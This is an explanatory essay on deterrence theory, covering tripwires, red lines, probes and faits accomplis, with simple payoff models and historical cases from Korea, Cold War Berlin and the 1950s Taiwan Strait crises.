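# Tripwires and red lines between rivals, and whether testing them forces escalation

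## What tripwires and red lines are, and when a test pays

Tripwires and red lines are two ways for a state or another organisation to commit in advance to respond if a rival takes a specified step. Both serve deterrence, which means discouraging an act by persuading the rival that it would lose more than it would gain. Much of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States tried to convince the Soviet Union that it would go to war for allies overseas. Governments and companies have since drawn similar lines around chemical weapons, uranium enrichment and advanced AI systems.

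The defender is the party that has made the commitment, and the challenger is the party that may test it. Neither word implies who is in the right. A test is a step that the challenger takes at least partly to learn whether the defender will respond, and a small, reversible test is a probe. The challenger wants to know the defender's resolve, meaning how much loss the defender will accept before it gives way. Outsiders can only estimate resolve, and a defender usually has reason to make its own look high. Escalation is a move to a more violent or damaging kind of action than either side was using before, so a defender can answer a test without escalating if it responds at the same level.

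### A statement or an arrangement

A red line is a stated limit. The defender says it will punish the challenger for crossing it, and the challenger has to judge whether that is true. Drawing the line requires little of the defender at the time. A red line can also cover things that troops can't physically block, such as the use of a weapon, or a capability threshold, which is a limit on what a weapon programme can do.

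A tripwire is an arrangement that makes a response hard to avoid once a rival has acted. The usual example is a small body of troops stationed on ground the rival might want. The political scientists George and Smoke (1974) explain in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* that the Western garrisons in Cold War Berlin were meant to be just large enough that the Soviet Union could not take the city quickly without a large and completely unambiguous military action. Such a force deprives the challenger of small, deniable options. It also keeps the defender from backing down quietly after an attack, because its own soldiers have been killed.

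Tripwires and red lines differ in degree. A government can still withdraw after its soldiers have died, and it may feel unable to back down from a threat made only in a speech. Many commitments combine the two. But a red line depends on the defender choosing to act after it is crossed, while a tripwire partly commits the defender in advance. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) considers tripwires often the best tool against quick seizures of territory, but he also lists drawbacks. Sending the troops can itself be a provocation, an ally's soldiers may not impress the challenger enough, and using American troops may not be worth the risks and costs.

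### How a party binds itself

Hardly anyone doubts that a country will fight an invader on its own soil. A threat is harder to believe when the defender might prefer not to carry it out once challenged. Suppose a defender would lose 10 by yielding and 15 by fighting. It may announce that it will fight, but a challenger that knows these figures will expect it to yield.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the American economist Thomas Schelling quoted his way out of this difficulty from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960): "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A defender with fewer choices can be in a stronger position than one with more, if the challenger knows the defender's choices are limited.

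Schelling treats this most fully in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966). His basic case is an army that burns the bridge behind it. An advancing enemy could have expected the army to retreat under enough pressure, but now must decide whether to start a clash with an army that can only fight. Schelling describes this with a term from accident law, the "last clear chance". When both sides dread a collision, the advantage often lies with the side that has made its rival the only one still able to avoid it.

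Standing orders can have some of the same effect. Schelling describes a 1949 Norwegian directive that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack, with or without government orders, and to treat any order to stop as false. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier that any hint of surrender, from any source, was enemy propaganda. Both seem to have been meant to maintain discipline and morale, and Schelling says only that their possible contribution to deterrence is worth considering. They are still close to a pure tripwire, because they take the decision away from the people most likely to back down.

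More commonly, a government stakes its honour and reputation. It signs a treaty or passes a resolution in public, so that giving way later would damage its reputation in a way that giving way beforehand would not. Schelling warns that a country that solemnly pledged itself to every small place on the map would make each pledge carry less weight. A third possibility is to appear reckless. His example is a bomb-maker in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, whom the London police leave alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with them. Schelling grants that such displays can work, but he doubts that a government that must look responsible can keep one up for long.

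Commitments also depend on one another. In Schelling's account, the United States had to react in one place because otherwise the Soviet leaders would not believe that it would react in the next. A defender can therefore be committed to ground that it does not much value, even without having said so. Schelling thinks that the United States had at most a slight formal obligation to India in 1962, but was virtually bound to help if China tried to overrun the country. Nor can a defender easily talk its way out, because a commitment that a declaration could cancel would have been worthless. He concludes that a commitment is less a policy than a prediction of what a government will do. He argues all of this from examples, which cannot settle how far a retreat in one place lowers belief in threats elsewhere.

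A threat such as "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other side also believes that stopping will keep it safe. Schelling observes that a challenger that expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to move, and to move sooner.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show that they are serious, tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by exposing themselves to harm that they will suffer only if they later back down. The main example is audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for making a threat and not carrying it out. Leaders sink costs by paying in advance, for instance by mobilising troops at great expense.

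The defender above, which loses 10 by yielding and 15 by fighting, shows how tied hands and sunk costs differ. If its leader publicly vows not to yield, and would lose a further 6 at home by backing down, the defender loses 16 by yielding and 15 by fighting, so it will fight. If the leader instead spends 3 on mobilising, the defender loses 13 by yielding and 18 by fighting. The gap is still 5, so the spending doesn't change the defender's choice. It is informative only because a defender that cared little about the stake would not have spent the money. Tied hands carry a danger that sunk costs do not, because a challenger that misses or disbelieves the signal now faces a defender that will fight when it would otherwise have yielded.

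In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, which becomes important when the signal is low-cost. Whether voters impose audience costs in practice is a separate empirical question. Slantchev later argued that military moves combine the two kinds: they cost money and make it harder to back down. A tripwire garrison fits that description better than it fits either category alone. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds installment costs and reducible costs, and reports experiments on all four mechanisms. Each improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

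### Three ways to challenge a commitment

George and Smoke built their theory on eleven cases after the Second World War in which American deterrence failed, wholly or in part. They distinguished three paths to failure, which Levy (2008) describes in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*.

One way to test a commitment is the fait accompli, a quick gain that the defender must either accept or start a fight to reverse. A challenger chooses this when it thinks the commitment is weak. Altman gives the example of a robber who meets a rich man holding a wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over (coercion), or grab it and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back (fait accompli). The grab can succeed without a credible threat, although one helps the robber keep the wallet afterwards. An essay in War on the Rocks cites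 Oran Young's description of the fait accompli as "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate". In Schelling's terms, the defender now has the "last clear chance" to avoid a fight. Before the gain, the defender only had to wait, but now it must make the challenger undo something. Schelling calls this compellence and considers it harder than deterrence because the defender has to move first, set a deadline and say how much withdrawal will be enough.

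A challenger that is unsure about an ambiguous commitment may prefer a limited probe, creating a small crisis that it can call off to press the defender to show what the commitment covers. In Schelling's description, the challenger stops a convoy or flies over a border, ready to call the incident an accident or the work of an unauthorised subordinate. If the defender resists, the excuse saves the challenger from backing down in public. If nobody objects, the challenger repeats the probe on a larger scale and begins to claim rights.

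The remaining path is controlled pressure. The challenger accepts that the commitment is firm and tries to wear it down by using some local advantage and by persuading the defender that its options are few and its risks too great. Schelling recounts a case from 1945 in which France was the defender and President Truman, its ally, was the challenger. French forces had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any effort to dislodge them as a hostile act. Without crossing this red line, Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the valley, and this worked.

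Salami tactics, a series of gains each too small to be worth a fight, fall somewhere between a probe and a fait accompli; the War on the Rocks essay classes them as a gradual form of fait accompli. They are hard to stop. Suppose a defender values a territory at 30 and expects to lose 20 by fighting. It will fight for the whole territory, but not for a fifth of it on its own, which is worth only 6. After it has lost two such slices, the remainder is worth 18, and it no longer has reason to fight even for everything that is left. A defender that sees this coming has to either treat the first slice as if it were the whole, which is difficult to justify to its public and its allies, or find a response that involves losses much smaller than 20.

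The wording of the line affects which of these methods a challenger can use. A vague commitment lets the defender back down gracefully, and Schelling points out that the challenger will expect it to do so. But Levy notes that precisely naming the acts that will bring a response also reveals which acts will not. A determined challenger can then do what George and Smoke called designing around the threat. No wording can close every gap, since no state starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers cross a border. Schelling's remedy is a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. If a defender sometimes reacts when it doesn't need to, challengers will be less tempted to use the loopholes.

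Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, takes the point about loopholes further and arrives at a different view of crises. In the established view, the two sides are signalling resolve, and the challenger wins concessions by seeming readier to fight. Altman sees a challenger that looks for gray areas in the defender's lines and takes as much as it can without firing on anyone. A small step is a test of the defender's resolve in the first account and simply a gain that the wording allowed in the second. It can be both at once, which is part of why defenders find it so hard to tell what a given step means.

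All three of George and Smoke's methods suit a challenger that wants to control its own risks. In Soviet doctrine, they write, even a high risk was acceptable if it was controllable, meaning that Moscow could reduce it unilaterally whenever it grew too large. According to Levy, they proposed that, with very few exceptions, a challenger acts only if it believes it can control the risks. They also suspected that a risk the challenger cannot calculate will deter it better than one it has calculated to be high. Levy finds this plausible and points to experiments in which people preferred a bet with known odds. But the evidence from the crises themselves is thin. George and Smoke chose failures of deterrence, so they had no clear successes for comparison, and they lacked the archives of the mainly Communist governments whose calculations they were describing. They themselves called the hypotheses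 provisional.

### Why a challenger would test on purpose

The simplest motive for a test is to learn how resolved the defender is. A challenger can estimate this better by provoking a small incident. Often, though, the challenger wants the gain itself, and the information is a by-product, as in salami tactics.

A test may also be aimed at the defender's allies. George and Smoke interpret the Soviet threat against West Berlin in November 1958 partly this way. An actual blockade would have united the Western allies, as it had ten years earlier. A vague and alarming threat of one was likely to make them argue about how to reply, and the only position they could all accept would probably be the least resolute. If the defender then does little, each ally has some reason to doubt that the defender would honor its guarantee to them.

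Some challengers may hope for an overreaction, since a violent answer to a trivial act can make the defender look like the aggressor and justify a step the challenger already wanted to take. Challengers probably fear an overreaction more often than they hope for one. George and Smoke judge that the danger of an irrational American overreaction usually strengthened deterrence, and that Moscow chose its method in 1958 partly because it kept that danger very low.

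Finally, the audience for a test may be at home. Leaders in trouble sometimes seek a foreign quarrel to restore their popularity, which is known as the rally-round-the-flag effect. Levy connects this with prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and take larger risks to avoid them. A leader who expects to lose office, or a state that has recently lost territory, may see a red line as a demand to accept a loss, and threats work less well on such a challenger. Threats also work less well on a state that is considering a preventive attack, meaning one made now because it expects its rival to be stronger later.

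### A game with numbers

A simple game can model the choice between attacking, probing and doing nothing. The challenger gains 10 if the defender yields, loses 20 if the defender fights, and gets 0 by abstaining. If the defender fights with probability p, a full challenge is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p on average, which is above zero only if p is below 1/3. With these payoffs, a defender needs to appear only slightly more than one-third likely to fight to deter an attack.

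The challenger can also probe. If the defender responds, the challenger withdraws and loses 2. If the defender does nothing, the challenger goes on to collect the full gain of 10. The expected value of a probe is therefore 10(1 − p) − 2p, or 10 − 12p, which is positive when p is below 5/6. When p is between 1/3 and 5/6, the commitment deters an attack but not a probe.

This assumes that an answered probe stays small. Suppose instead that one in five answered probes runs out of control, whatever either side intended, and the challenger loses 20. The average loss is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6. The probe is worth 10 − 15.6p, and the limit on p falls to about 0.64.

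| The challenger's move | Gain if the defender yields | Average loss if the defender responds | The move pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full challenge | 10 | 20 | 1/3 (0.33) |
| Probe that always stays small | 10 | 2 | 5/6 (0.83) |
| Probe of which one in five answered runs out of control | 10 | 5.6 | 0.64 |

In each row, the limit is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Against a defender with a one-half chance of responding, a probe is no longer worthwhile once the average loss reaches 10. With the figures above, that happens when about 44 in every 100 answered probes run out of control. The defender would be in those fights too, so deterring probes this way would also put it at high risk.

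The game overstates the gain from probing, because an unanswered probe seldom wins the whole prize. If it won only half, a gain of 5, the limit for the probe that always stays small would fall from 5/6 to 5/7, or about 0.71. The gap between deterring attacks and deterring probes would still be wide.

The motives change the figures more than this does. A leader who gains 3 at home from a confrontation comes out 1 ahead even when the defender answers, and so will probe a defender who is certain to respond, as long as the confrontation stays small. If a challenger's position is getting worse, so that waiting leaves it with -5 instead of 0, a full challenge is better than waiting whenever p is below 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the small probe is better than waiting at every value of p. This illustrates Schelling's point about assurances, that a defender can strengthen deterrence without changing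 its threat by making inaction more comfortable for the other side.

In the table, the probe does better than the full challenge at every value of p above zero, so the game gives a challenger no reason to choose a fait accompli. But the game leaves out the warning that a probe gives the defender. Levy notes that a gradual challenge gives the defender time to strengthen its position, as well as giving the challenger feedback with which to refine its tactics. When p is very low, the probe's advantage may be too small to make up for that warning. At p = 0.05 the probe is worth 9.4 and the full challenge 8.5, and a defender who used the time to bring up reinforcements could easily wipe out the difference. This agrees with George and Smoke's finding that challengers turn to the fait accompli when they see a weak commitment.

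### When the answer may be a bluff

So far p has stood for both the chance that the defender responds to an attack and the chance that it responds to a probe. These chances may differ. Going to war does a defender serious harm, but turning back a patrol or sending an escort with the next convoy usually does not. A defender that would yield to a full attack may therefore still respond to a probe, hoping the challenger will think it is resolute.

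Suppose the challenger believes that one defender in four is resolute, meaning it would fight a full attack, and the rest would yield. Attacking without probing is worth three-quarters of 10 minus a quarter of 20, or 2.5 on average. If only resolute defenders answer probes, a probe reveals which kind the challenger faces. Three times in four the challenger meets no answer and gains 10, and once in four it loses 2 and withdraws, so probing is worth 7 on average.

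Now suppose irresolute defenders bluff two times in three. The challenger then meets an answer from a resolute defender a quarter of the time and from a bluffer half of the time, so only one in three defenders who answer is resolute. That is exactly the share at which a full attack stops being worthwhile, so the challenger has nothing to gain by pressing on, and the bluff works. The value of the probe drops from 7 to 1. If irresolute defenders always bluffed, an answer would carry no information. The challenger's estimate that the defender is resolute would stay at one in four, and it would attack anyway.

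Bluffing helps the defender by making the probe much less attractive, but the full challenge is still worth 2.5 to the challenger, which is now more than the probe. A challenger that has learned not to trust the defender's responses to small tests may skip them and go straight to the fait accompli.

A defender with a better reputation does not have this problem. If the challenger believes that half of all defenders are resolute, a full attack has an expected payoff of −5. If even irresolute defenders answer every probe, a challenger who probes loses 2, learns nothing and still has no reason to attack. On these assumptions probing is pointless, so there is no range in which this defender's commitment deters attacks but still invites probes.

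A test reveals nothing about resolve only if irresolute defenders can answer it with little risk or difficulty, and often they cannot. If one answered probe in five runs out of control, a bluffer who answers accepts a one-in-five chance of a fight it never meant to have. Some irresolute defenders will then let the probe pass, which makes an answer better evidence of resolve but occasionally leads to a real fight. The same logic underlies Fearon's finding that leaders do not bluff when signaling has serious enough consequences for them. An answer may also need the consent of allies who disagree, or take place where the challenger has the advantage. A challenger who wants to learn from a test therefore has reason to choose a spot where an irresolute defender would find it awkward to respond. The gray areas that attract challengers seeking easy gains are often such spots.

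## Small garrisons in South Korea and West Berlin, 1948–1961

In the first half of 1950 the United States had a few hundred soldiers in South Korea, and later in the decade it had several thousand in West Berlin. Neither force could have stopped an invasion. North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. The Soviet Union and East Germany repeatedly pressured West Berlin between 1948 and 1961 but never attacked it. Both cases now serve as evidence in a dispute over whether tripwires deter attacks.

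### How a garrison too small to hold might deter

*Alliance Relations and Berlin* (Schake and Nakasone, 2021) describes West Berlin as indefensible, 100 miles inside East German territory and surrounded by 124 Soviet and East German divisions. General Eisenhower had advised President Truman that the post-war division of Germany should not give the West any rights or responsibilities in the city.

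Schelling thought the garrison protected the city anyway. He asked what 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 Allied ones, could do there, and answered: "Bluntly, they can die." He reasoned that if the troops stood where the attack had to come, an attacker couldn't take the ground without killing or capturing them. Their deaths would anger people at home, some of whom would want revenge. The deaths would also put the government's reputation at stake, because allies and rivals elsewhere would be watching to see whether it abandoned its own soldiers. Giving way would then harm the government more than fighting, so it would send a larger force and the war would widen. An attacker that foresaw all this would leave the garrison alone.

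Schelling conflated public anger with national reputation, but they affect different people. Anger moves voters, and a leader can stoke or calm it. Reputation is what foreign governments expect a state to do next time, and it should matter most to a state with many allies to protect.

Stationing troops abroad is meant to make a promise of defence harder to escape than a treaty alone does. The United States deliberately wrote loopholes into its post-war alliances, and the North Atlantic Treaty lets each member decide what help to send. France argued its way out of its obligations to Czechoslovakia in 1938. A government ought to find it harder to justify staying out of a war once its own soldiers have been killed, and some analysts think NATO's current battalions in the Baltic states serve the same purpose.

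The defender in the earlier example lost 10 by yielding and 15 by fighting. If it would lose a further 7 by leaving its soldiers' deaths unanswered, it loses 17 by yielding, so it will fight. If the public is less angry than expected and the extra loss is only 3, the defender loses 13 by yielding and gives way. It also gives way, even with the full 7, if the attacker overruns the ground in days and digs in so well that the defender would lose 20 by retaking it.

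The political scientists Poast and Reiter (2021), in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, object to relying on tripwires. They argue that soldiers' deaths may leave the public wanting to get out, and that an attacker who expects to win quickly may strike regardless of what the public wants. They add that attackers can misjudge the defender, as when Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 wrongly expected the American or British public to prefer peace. Poast and Reiter would rather send a force large enough to stop or slow an attack.

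### Do soldiers' deaths lead to a wider war?

The deaths of American troops have not always led the United States to fight. Attackers killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, and both times the United States eventually withdrew without a public backlash. In the autumn of 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. These cases show that deaths don't compel a government to fight. They are weaker evidence about a garrison like Berlin's, because none of these men died in an invasion of an ally that the United States had promised to defend.

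Survey experiments address the question more directly. *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (Good Authority; excerpted in HotAir 2018) describes one in which Americans read about possible interventions on behalf of a country under attack. The researchers varied the details between respondents to estimate how much each one changed support for intervening.

| What respondents read | Compared with | Change in support, in percentage points |
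|---|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops in the country | No troops | About +3 |
| Tens of thousands of American troops there | No troops | About +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the United States | No treaty | About +5 |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | No approval | About +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | About −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | About −15 |
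| Several thousand American casualties expected | Several hundred | About −8 |

A small force raised public support as much as a large one, as Schelling's argument implies, but neither raised it by much. The prospect of failure affected support about five times as much. This favours Poast and Reiter's preference for larger forces, because troops may raise support more by improving the odds of winning than by merely being there.

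The experiment varied only the presence of troops, and the article notes that deaths might have a stronger effect. Musgrave and Ward tested this in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), which reports two experiments about hypothetical enemy attacks on American troops overseas. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the answers fit a desire for revenge better than a concern for reputation. In *The tripwire effect* (2023), they used conjoint experiments, which vary many features of a scenario at once, and vignettes, which vary a few details of a short story. They concluded that the tripwire effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

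Other surveys give the tripwire somewhat more support. Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president who threatens to push out an invader and then does nothing. They disapproved more strongly when 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect in Britain when the scenario included the deaths of four pilots. But both studies measured blame for a broken threat, and voters can think badly of a leader for backing down without wanting the war.

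These respondents all reacted to a few lines of text. A real attack would be followed by news coverage and speeches, which could make the effect larger, depending on what the leader chose to say. Rachel Stein, who studied revenge and support for war, describes a vengeful public as a latent source of support that leaders can activate. If she is right, soldiers' deaths make it easier for a government to fight when it already wants to, but leave a reluctant government some room to refuse. An attacker would then have to guess what the leader wants, and a tripwire was meant to remove that uncertainty.

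### Korea, 1949 and 1950

Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, needed Soviet help to conquer the South, and he first approached Stalin about it in March 1949. Stalin did not object in principle, but he began by asking how many American troops were in the South. Kim said there might be as many as 20,000, and he estimated the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin declined, and one of his main reasons was that the Americans would "interfere in case of hostilities".

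Most of the American troops then went home. When Moscow asked again in September 1949, North Korea estimated that 500 to 2,400 remained. Officials in Washington described the reduced presence as a trip-wire. Early in 1950, Kim again asked for permission to invade, promising to take Seoul within days. Stalin agreed in April. He wanted the war over before the Americans could "come to their senses". Kim also assured him that South Koreans would rise up in support. The invasion began on 25 June. When Stalin heard that North Korean forces had shot down American bombers, he urged Kim to hurry, because a quicker conquest would leave less chance of intervention.

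Poast and Reiter conclude that a substantial force deterred an invasion of South Korea in 1949 and that a tripwire failed to deter one in 1950. Stalin wrongly thought North Korea could win before American reinforcements arrived. He doesn't seem to have thought the United States would be indifferent. The United States intervened within days and fought for three years, probably more because a Communist state had openly invaded than because of the fate of the few hundred Americans already there.

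Much else had changed between the two years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Chinese Communists won their civil war that autumn. Stalin had also come to think a Korean war might help Moscow keep control of the Communist world and stop China from competing to lead it. Any of these could have made him more willing to take a risk, whatever the number of American troops.

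The documents give little support to the more familiar explanation, that Stalin approved the invasion because he no longer expected the Americans to fight after a speech in January 1950 by Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state. Acheson described a defence perimeter running from the Aleutian Islands through Japan to the Ryukyus, which appeared to leave South Korea outside. But he also said that the United Nations would resist aggression in the region, and Soviet and Chinese officials privately called the speech a "smokescreen". Stalin was still worrying about American intervention months later.

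The two years would be hard to interpret even if nothing else had changed. By Kim's figures, the 20,000 Americans made up a quarter of the forces defending the South, and killing them might also have brought a wider war. Stalin's remark that they would interfere is consistent with fear of either their fighting strength or that wider war. Withdrawing them weakened the defence and gave Moscow a reason to think that Washington cared less about Korea. Those who stayed were largely military instructors, so they made a poorer tripwire than formed units would have. Evidence from one country over two years can't separate these effects, though statistics on many deployments can partly separate them.

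The documents show that Stalin cared about the number of American troops and about speed, but they don't establish that the withdrawal was necessary for the invasion or enough to cause it.

### Four tests of West Berlin

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. George and Smoke describe this as an attempt to make the Western powers choose between staying in the city and going ahead with a separate West German state. The blockade tested whether the Western powers would use force to reopen the routes. They sent no armed convoy and instead supplied the city by air, on a scale that nobody had expected. To stop the flights, the Soviet side would have had to fire first, on transport aircraft, and it did not. Reiter (2025), in the introduction to *Untied Hands*, denies that Soviet pilots flew dangerously close to Western aircraft in order to raise the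 risk of an accidental war.

The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949. The Western powers kept West Berlin and got the West German state they wanted. George and Smoke date the firm American commitment to West Berlin from the blockade, so the Soviet test strengthened the commitment it challenged.

By the autumn of 1958 about ten thousand East Germans a month were reaching West Berlin. On 10 November the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said in a speech that the time had come for East Germany to control access to the city. Four days later Soviet personnel held three American army trucks on the motorway outside Berlin for eight and a half hours. General Norstad, the commander of NATO's forces in Europe, thought this was a probe. He planned to send a test convoy and, if the Soviets detained it, to rescue it "by minimum force necessary". The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go ahead at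 once, but Eisenhower, by then president, suspended all convoys to allow time to consult the allies first. He lifted the suspension before 27 November, and the next convoys passed without incident.

On 27 November the Soviet Union proposed turning West Berlin into a "free city", largely under East German control. If there was no adequate agreement within six months, it would hand the access routes to East Germany. Khrushchev was testing whether the allies still trusted the American nuclear threat now that he had long-range missiles. He predicted that if East Germany closed the routes, the West would have to accept the closure or start the shooting. If it started the shooting, it would lose to stronger local forces and then have to choose between defeat and a nuclear war it could not win. NATO's governments partly believed him about the missiles but largely rejected the rest.

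The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was somewhat flexible. The day before the note arrived, he had suggested that the United States could accept East German officials at the checkpoints as "agents" of the Soviet Union. Over the winter he put together a package of minor concessions, which the Kremlin declined, apparently hoping to do better later. The note was vague enough that starting talks might count as meeting the deadline, and 27 May 1959 passed quietly, without anyone having closed a road. George and Smoke judge that American deterrence had prevented the blockade but not the threat of one, which nearly won the Soviet Union significant concessions.

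The two sides had agreed to discuss Berlin again at a summit in Paris in 1960, but the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that Khrushchev thought his chances might improve with the younger and less experienced John F. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961. That summer Kennedy's government put half of the Strategic Air Command's bomber wings on 15-minute alert and readied three army divisions for emergency deployment to Europe. According to an account published by the CIA, Soviet and East German soldiers increased their harassment of American vehicles and troop trains.

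On 13 August 1961 East Germany closed the border between East and West Berlin and began to build the Berlin Wall. This tested whether the Western powers would use force to keep the crossings open. The builders stayed on their own side of the line and left the garrisons and their supply routes alone, so the closure did not affect what Kennedy had publicly committed himself to in July, which was West Berlin and access to it. The Western governments protested but let the barrier stand. A week later Kennedy sent about 1,500 more soldiers up the motorway to West Berlin, and they arrived without a fight.

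The Wall ended the flow of refugees, which had been East Germany's most urgent problem. It was the challenger's most successful test in Berlin, and it was a step that the Western commitment did not cover.

According to *Showdown at Checkpoint Charlie*, the last confrontation began on 22 October 1961, when East German guards stopped the car of E. Allan Lightner, the senior American diplomat in West Berlin, who was on his way to the opera in East Berlin. He refused to show his passport, saying that only Soviet officials had the right to ask for it, and the guards turned him back. General Lucius Clay, Kennedy's representative in the city, then sent American civilians through the crossing under military escort and brought up tanks. On 27 October Soviet tanks drew up opposite them. The two lines faced each other for about sixteen hours, until Kennedy and Khrushchev had exchanged private messages.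 The Soviet tanks pulled back first and the American tanks followed.

East Germany was testing whether American officials would accept its authority at the border. Clay wanted to show that the Soviet Union was really in charge there, which became clear when Soviet tanks arrived. Neither side fired. Clay had gone some way beyond what Washington planned, and historians disagree about whether he strengthened the American position or put Kennedy's policy of negotiation at risk.

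### Was there an attack to deter?

None of these tests touched the tripwire itself, because nobody attacked the garrisons. Schelling took the absence of an attack as a sign that the garrisons worked. Poast and Reiter reply that, according to declassified records, Soviet leaders did not want to invade West Berlin during the blockade or between 1958 and 1961, so the garrisons had nothing to deter.

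The records that later became available show Soviet and East German leaders discussing East Germany's economy, the refugees, Western recognition of the East German state and the possibility of closing access to West Berlin. The records do not mention an invasion, even as a contingency. In June 1959 Khrushchev said privately that it was not worth pushing "the west to the wall". In the summer of 1961 the Soviet Union and its allies, who saw themselves as the defenders in this case, discussed how NATO might react to the border closure and whether their own forces could deter NATO.

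This is a serious problem for the usual reading of Berlin, that the lack of an attack proves the tripwire worked. The garrisons may still have had an effect. Leaders may not bother to discuss an option they have long regarded as too dangerous, and the presence of American, British and French soldiers could have been one reason Soviet leaders saw an attack that way. No archive can show what they would have discussed if West Berlin had been empty of Western troops. Still, if they had badly wanted to seize the city and held back out of fear, somebody would probably have raised the idea, if only to reject it. The lack of such discussion therefore supports Poast and Reiter's argument, though not conclusively.

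Soviet caution in these crises suggests that Moscow was afraid of something. Soviet forces did not shoot at the airlift, and Moscow never carried out its ultimatum. George and Smoke, writing before the archives opened, thought the Kremlin found American deterrence credible enough to avoid the more open options. But NATO's armies and the American nuclear force backed the garrisons, so it is impossible to tell from these crises how much the garrisons themselves added to deterrence.

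West Berlin was also a less tempting target than South Korea. A quick conquest of the South would have given North Korea the whole peninsula and, Kim expected, a population ready to support it. Taking West Berlin would have given the Soviet Union little territory worth defending and few resources for its armies, and the Soviets would still have faced NATO. A tripwire force that appeared to deter an attack on West Berlin might not have deterred one where a quick conquest offered more.

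### Whether Washington wanted its hands tied

The theory assumes that the defender gives up some choice in order to be believed. Reiter argues that governments very rarely do this, because fighting the wrong war could be disastrous, especially with nuclear weapons. They prefer to sink costs, which makes a commitment more credible without obliging them to fight. In his account, none of Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy sent small contingents to Europe in order to oblige the United States to fight. He finds that during the Berlin crises of 1958–1959 and 1961, American officials recognised that soldiers' deaths might drag the country into an unwanted war, and took steps to make such deaths less likely.

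Eisenhower's suspension of the convoys in November 1958 fits this well. Norstad's plan could have put American troops in a firefight within hours of a Soviet refusal, and Eisenhower postponed it. The reinforcement of August 1961 fits less well, because Kennedy sent another 1,500 soldiers to an indefensible city at the height of a crisis. He may have been thinking mainly of West Berliners' morale rather than trying to commit himself to fight, but the soldiers would still have been in the way of an attack.

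Reiter's evidence also partly supports the tripwire theory. If officials tried to prevent deaths because they feared being drawn into a war, they must have thought that deaths could draw them in. Reiter accepts part of this, saying that governments avoid such commitments because at least some of them would bind. He also thinks that states often doubt whether the loss of a small contingent would set off a demand for revenge. A government can hold both beliefs, but they have opposite implications for how much a rival should fear a tripwire.

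Soviet leaders could have treated the garrison as a tripwire even if no American president had meant it as one. Likewise, an American step meant to avoid a clash could make the commitment look weaker to outsiders. George and Smoke note that Eisenhower's memoirs give no sign that he or his advisers worried about this when he stopped the convoys. The Soviet ultimatum arrived about two weeks after the trucks were held up, although Moscow had been preparing its Berlin campaign since September and might well have sent it anyway.

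## The Taiwan Strait crises, 1954–1958

In September 1958, Communist China was shelling Quemoy, an island within artillery range of its coast that was held by troops of the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The United States had promised to defend Taiwan but had deliberately left open whether it would fight for Quemoy. President Eisenhower sent the navy to escort supply ships to the island. By one insider's account, the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, privately called the shelling a probe of American determination. The shelling is the clearest case of a challenger setting out to test an ambiguous commitment.

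### What the United States promised in 1954 and 1955

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and withdrew to Taiwan, then often called Formosa. They kept some small islands just off the mainland, including Quemoy (Jinmen), Matsu and, further north, the Dachens. From 1950 a few American destroyers patrolled the strait, and the United States could quickly send many more ships and aircraft. Slack (2018), in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, treats the patrol as a mobile tripwire.

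Chiang wanted a formal alliance with the United States. Slack writes that China hoped to prevent one and to find out which territory the United States would defend. On 3 September 1954 Chinese guns fired about 6,000 shells at Quemoy in five hours and killed two American military advisers, whose presence there had been secret. The United States sent three aircraft carriers towards the strait. Three of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended bombing the mainland, but Eisenhower refused.

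The two allies signed their defence treaty on 2 December 1954. It covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, and could extend to "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". The treaty neither named the offshore islands nor excluded them.

Mao was then preparing to seize the Dachens. In cables between June 1954 and February 1955, he repeatedly told his commanders not to attack while American forces were in the area. Visits by American ships delayed the operation more than once. On 18 January 1955, with no American forces nearby, 10,000 Chinese soldiers took the neighbouring island of Yijiangshan from about a thousand defenders in two hours.

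Eleven days later Eisenhower signed the Formosa Resolution, in which the U.S. Congress (1955) authorised him to use force to protect Taiwan and the Pescadores. The resolution also covered "related positions and territories of that area now in friendly hands", if he judged that defending Taiwan required it. Eisenhower could now fight for Quemoy and Matsu without asking Congress again, but he was not obliged to.

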